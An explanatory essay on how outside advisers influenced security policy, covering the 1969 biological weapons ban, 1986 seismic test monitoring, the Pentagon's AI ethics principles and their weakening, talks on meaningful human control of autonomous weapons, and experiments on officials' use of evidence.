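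Meselson and other outside experts reached the right people in time. In August 1969 a group of them wrote to Kissinger asking for a thorough study and a public debate before the government announced its position. In September Meselson circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical or biological weapons in war, which the United States had never ratified. Nixon's decision included sending the protocol to the Senate. The American ambassador to the United Nations had also asked Kissinger for this, so the match between Meselson's paper and the decision is weak evidence that the paper made a difference.

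Nixon and Kissinger could have said whether Meselson's advice made a difference, but neither mentions the decision to give up biological weapons in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. On the surviving evidence, the United States would probably have given up most of these weapons at about the same time without Meselson, but he probably helped to convince Kissinger that it could give up all of them without much military loss.

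Meselson has a better claim to credit for the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The November announcement left their status unclear, and officials argued over whether to count them as chemical or biological. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits "one man" with Nixon's decision to end military research on toxins too. The dates fit that account. According to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, Meselson privately circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" in January 1970, and Nixon extended the ban to toxins on 14 February.

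The choice was narrow and the agencies disagreed, so one good paper could have changed the outcome. But some officials already wanted the same result, and it would have looked odd to destroy a bacterium and keep its poison. Crediting the decision to one man therefore overstates his influence.

An adviser can persuade their own government and still fail to stop a rival. Meselson's advice changed American policy but had less effect on the danger from biological weapons, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme.

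### The 1986 seismometers

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused. His officials said the United States needed to keep testing and could not be sure of detecting Soviet cheating.

On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each side would put three seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran negotiated the agreement for the NRDC, and Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, negotiated it for the academy. That July, American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Semipalatinsk test site.

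An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists estimate its power, or yield, from the size of the waves. For Semipalatinsk they later settled on roughly

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Someone who wanted to cheat could set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which can make the seismic waves about 70 times smaller. Magnitude rises by one each time the waves get ten times larger, so a 70-fold reduction lowers it by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85.

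| Explosion at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 150 kilotons, the limit in a 1974 treaty | 6.08 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 |
| 1 kiloton in a large cavity | 2.60 |

Distant stations could easily detect the larger explosions. The muffled bomb was harder to detect, and it was the best argument for stations inside the country. The Kazakh sites were very quiet, and the hard rock carried high-frequency waves well. In September 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of only 10 and 20 tonnes. If the formula holds for such small explosions, a 10-tonne explosion has a magnitude of about 2.95, only a little above the muffled bomb's.

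But detecting a weak signal is easier than identifying it, because mining and small earthquakes produce many signals of that size and an inspector has to tell them from a bomb. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a good network could monitor a limit of about 10 kilotons with high confidence, but that a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons would be much harder to check.

Rock also mattered to a separate dispute, over the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. In Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the seismic waves than in Kazakhstan, the usual formula for a test's magnitude is about 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield). An analyst who applied it to a legal Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 would get 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. American officials allowed for some of this difference, and the argument was about how much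 to allow. The new stations helped by showing how well waves travelled through Kazakh rock. They could not measure Soviet bombs directly, because the Soviet authorities had them switched off during tests when testing resumed in February 1987.

The project's main effect was political. Critics of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union would never let Americans put instruments near its test sites, and now it had done so. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped such tests and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in October.

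The United States continued testing until 1992, so the seismologists did not change its policy for six years. They had answered the objection about cheating, but Reagan's officials also wanted testing for its own sake. An adviser should find out whether a government would change course if its stated objection were answered.

The project had more influence in Moscow. Gorbachev was already moving towards accepting inspections, and in September 1986 his government agreed to let foreign officers inspect troop exercises. But Velikhov gave the NRDC direct access to Gorbachev, which Evangelista considered essential, and the scientists offered a way to make the Soviet halt to testing more credible. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, which would have been harder to arrange if a private group had not gone first.

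### The Pentagon's AI principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed five ethical principles for military AI in *AI Principles*. The board had spent 15 months on the study, consulting more than 100 experts and reading almost 200 pages of public comments. The Pentagon announced its own version four months later in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

The five headings are identical, which is very good evidence that the board supplied the text. But the Pentagon softened parts of it.

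| Principle | The board's proposal | The Pentagon's version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use "appropriate levels of judgment" | The same, with "and care" added |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Experts understand how a system works and can audit it | Almost the same, for "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness | Test safety, security and effectiveness |
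| Governable | A person or the system itself can switch it off if it escalates a conflict or misbehaves | Able to switch off systems that show "unintended behavior" |

The board had argued over the last of these. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reported that some members thought an early draft left too much to chance, so the board added the words on "human or automated" shutdown. The Pentagon later removed those words and the reference to escalation. A representative of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and campaign group, had also asked that autonomous systems switch themselves off if they lose contact with their operators, but neither version of the principles includes this.

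The board's first principle mainly repeated existing Pentagon policy. Some of its wording came from a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The Pentagon would probably have adopted some principles without the board, because its 2018 AI strategy had promised them. Klare traced the board's study to the revolt by Google's staff over Project Maven. The Pentagon needed engineers from Silicon Valley and wanted to reassure them. He also saw the study as a response of sorts to campaigners who wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. The staff and campaigners therefore deserve some credit for the existence of the principles, and the board deserves some for their content.

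The board thought the principles might not last. The first of its 12 further recommendations was that the Pentagon issue them in a form that would "ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. The Pentagon partly did so, telling developers to follow them in a 2023 revision of the directive on autonomous weapons and setting up an office for responsible AI. But it set out much of the system in memos. Alissa Czyz, who led a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said a 2021 memo on responsible AI was "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

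Then the Pentagon's priorities changed. In August 2025 it moved its chief AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* called the move "an effective demotion". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that does not mention the principles. According to the Department of War (2026), "responsible AI" now means avoiding models with ideological tuning or limits on lawful military use. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

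The strategy set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles are not in a statute, so the board could presumably waive them. The advisers who wrote them could not object as a group because the Pentagon was merging their board into a new one.

The GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during the gap.

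The GAO also surveyed officials in charge of 10 AI projects, out of more than 300. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The survey still shows that the principles had some effect on engineers' work, though an uneven one.

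The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials in the Pentagon's AI office had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

Advisers can worry too much about the principles. A former senior defence official told Defense One that such policies are "window dressing" as long as standards for testing software stay high, because bad software will then never reach the troops. That is sensible, and it suggests that advisers should care most about who does the testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees the armed services' testing by about half.

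### Meaningful human control

In April 2013, Article 36, a small British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. The phrase was new enough that its spread could be traced.

Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and several used Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" at the first meeting. The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. Governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted a few safeguards could both say they supported it. Article 36 hoped the talks would then settle what "meaningful" required.

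The American government preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it had adopted five months before Article 36's paper. Control suggests that someone can still stop or redirect an attack, while a commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch the weapon. In 2019 the countries in the talks agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they adopted neither phrase. Later drafts combined the two, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

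Article 36 therefore changed the language of the talks, and probably their subject. Early arguments were largely about how to define an autonomous weapon. The phrase let diplomats discuss what people must do, even if they could not agree on a definition. But Human Rights Watch and a UN investigator were warning about these weapons at about the same time, so governments would probably have begun talks without Article 36. The Pentagon's directive also shows that the idea of a human role did not come only from campaigners.

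The campaigners have had much less success with binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition to which Article 36 belongs, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Before a review conference in November 2026, experts from the countries in the talks had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

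Before the conference, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

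On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts may recommend whether the result should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

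After 13 years, a small group's phrase has shaped a draft that no government has to obey. A treaty would also be hard to check because, as Fujimoto and Benz argue, AI still has no equivalent of the measurements that nuclear inspectors use. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person approved its last strike, so anyone who wants to make human control a rule will need to propose records that an inspector could read.

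### Experiments on officials

Historical cases cannot show what an official would have done without the advice. Experiments can come closer, because researchers can randomly choose which officials receive advice and compare them with the rest.

The best-known experiment is reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), which covers 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini invited a random group of mayors to a session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. More than a year later, they asked officials whether their municipalities were using such letters. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality was using them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

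This is a large effect for one short meeting. It also means that nine out of ten mayors who attended did what they would have done anyway, so an adviser who briefs one minister should not expect to change what that minister does.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that Brazilian officials would give up raffle tickets to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs once they did. The officials valued larger studies more, but on average they did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

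Officials do not always treat evidence so sensibly. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish local politicians figures comparing public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that conflicted with their opinion of privatisation. Giving them more evidence made them rely more on that opinion.

Even officials who test a policy themselves may not use the result. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 73 trials of letters and other messages in 30 American cities. The cities adopted the tested version after only 27% of the trials, and strong results made surprisingly little difference. Adoption was 67% when the city was already sending a message before the trial, but 12% when the message was new. An adviser may therefore do better to rewrite a form that officials already use than to propose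 a new procedure, even if the new procedure is better.

These results may not carry over to secret military decisions. A mayor can try a reminder letter for very little money, see within months whether people pay, and stop if they do not. Building a weapon costs far more and is hard to reverse, and the weapon may never face a real test. Enemies can also change tactics in response, and manufacturers can lose contracts.

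The researchers also had hundreds of similar mayors to compare, while a country has only one defence secretary. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because an outside adviser may not know what officials have already read, and nobody can publish the result. The findings on motivated reasoning and routine probably apply to defence ministries too, since soldiers and officials are prone to both, but the figure of 10 percentage points almost certainly does not.

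### What made advice last

The four pieces of advice ended up in very different forms, and this explains much of what happened to them later.

| Advice | What carried it | Who could undo it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up biological weapons | A presidential order, then a treaty and a criminal law | The president could leave the treaty; Congress would have to repeal the law | In force |
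| Monitor nuclear tests from inside the country | A private agreement, then an international network with its own staff | The countries that pay for and host the stations | Network working; test ban treaty not in force |
| Follow ethical principles for military AI | Memos and a directive | The Secretary of War | No announced withdrawal, but few staff |
| Keep meaningful human control | Wording in draft rules | Any country that blocks consensus | Talks run until 2028 |

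Nixon's order could have gone the way of the AI principles, since a later president could have reversed it without anyone's approval. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, made that harder. A 1990 law made it a crime for anyone in the United States to develop biological weapons. Destroying the stockpile also helped, because a president who changed course would have had to rebuild it.

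Staff can put an idea into practice even without a treaty in force. The 1996 test ban treaty still has not taken effect, partly because the United States has not ratified it, but an organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide monitoring network, including seismic stations, that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The responsible AI division at the Pentagon had the authority to hire ten people, but that authority is of little use if a superior can leave seven of the posts empty.

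Advice can take effect quickly when lawmakers fund it. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard warned that it might lose control of its nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who were already looking for a way to help, and within weeks Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying the weapons. Congress renewed the funding year after year, and the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. But the programme depended on Russian consent, and Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

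Advisers usually cannot obtain a law or a treaty, but they can ask for smaller commitments that also make a policy harder to abandon. They can ask for a named official to report on progress by a fixed date, or for a budget line that someone would have to decide openly to remove. They can also give a legislator a draft clause that would make the policy binding, ideally while the minister who accepted the advice is still in office.
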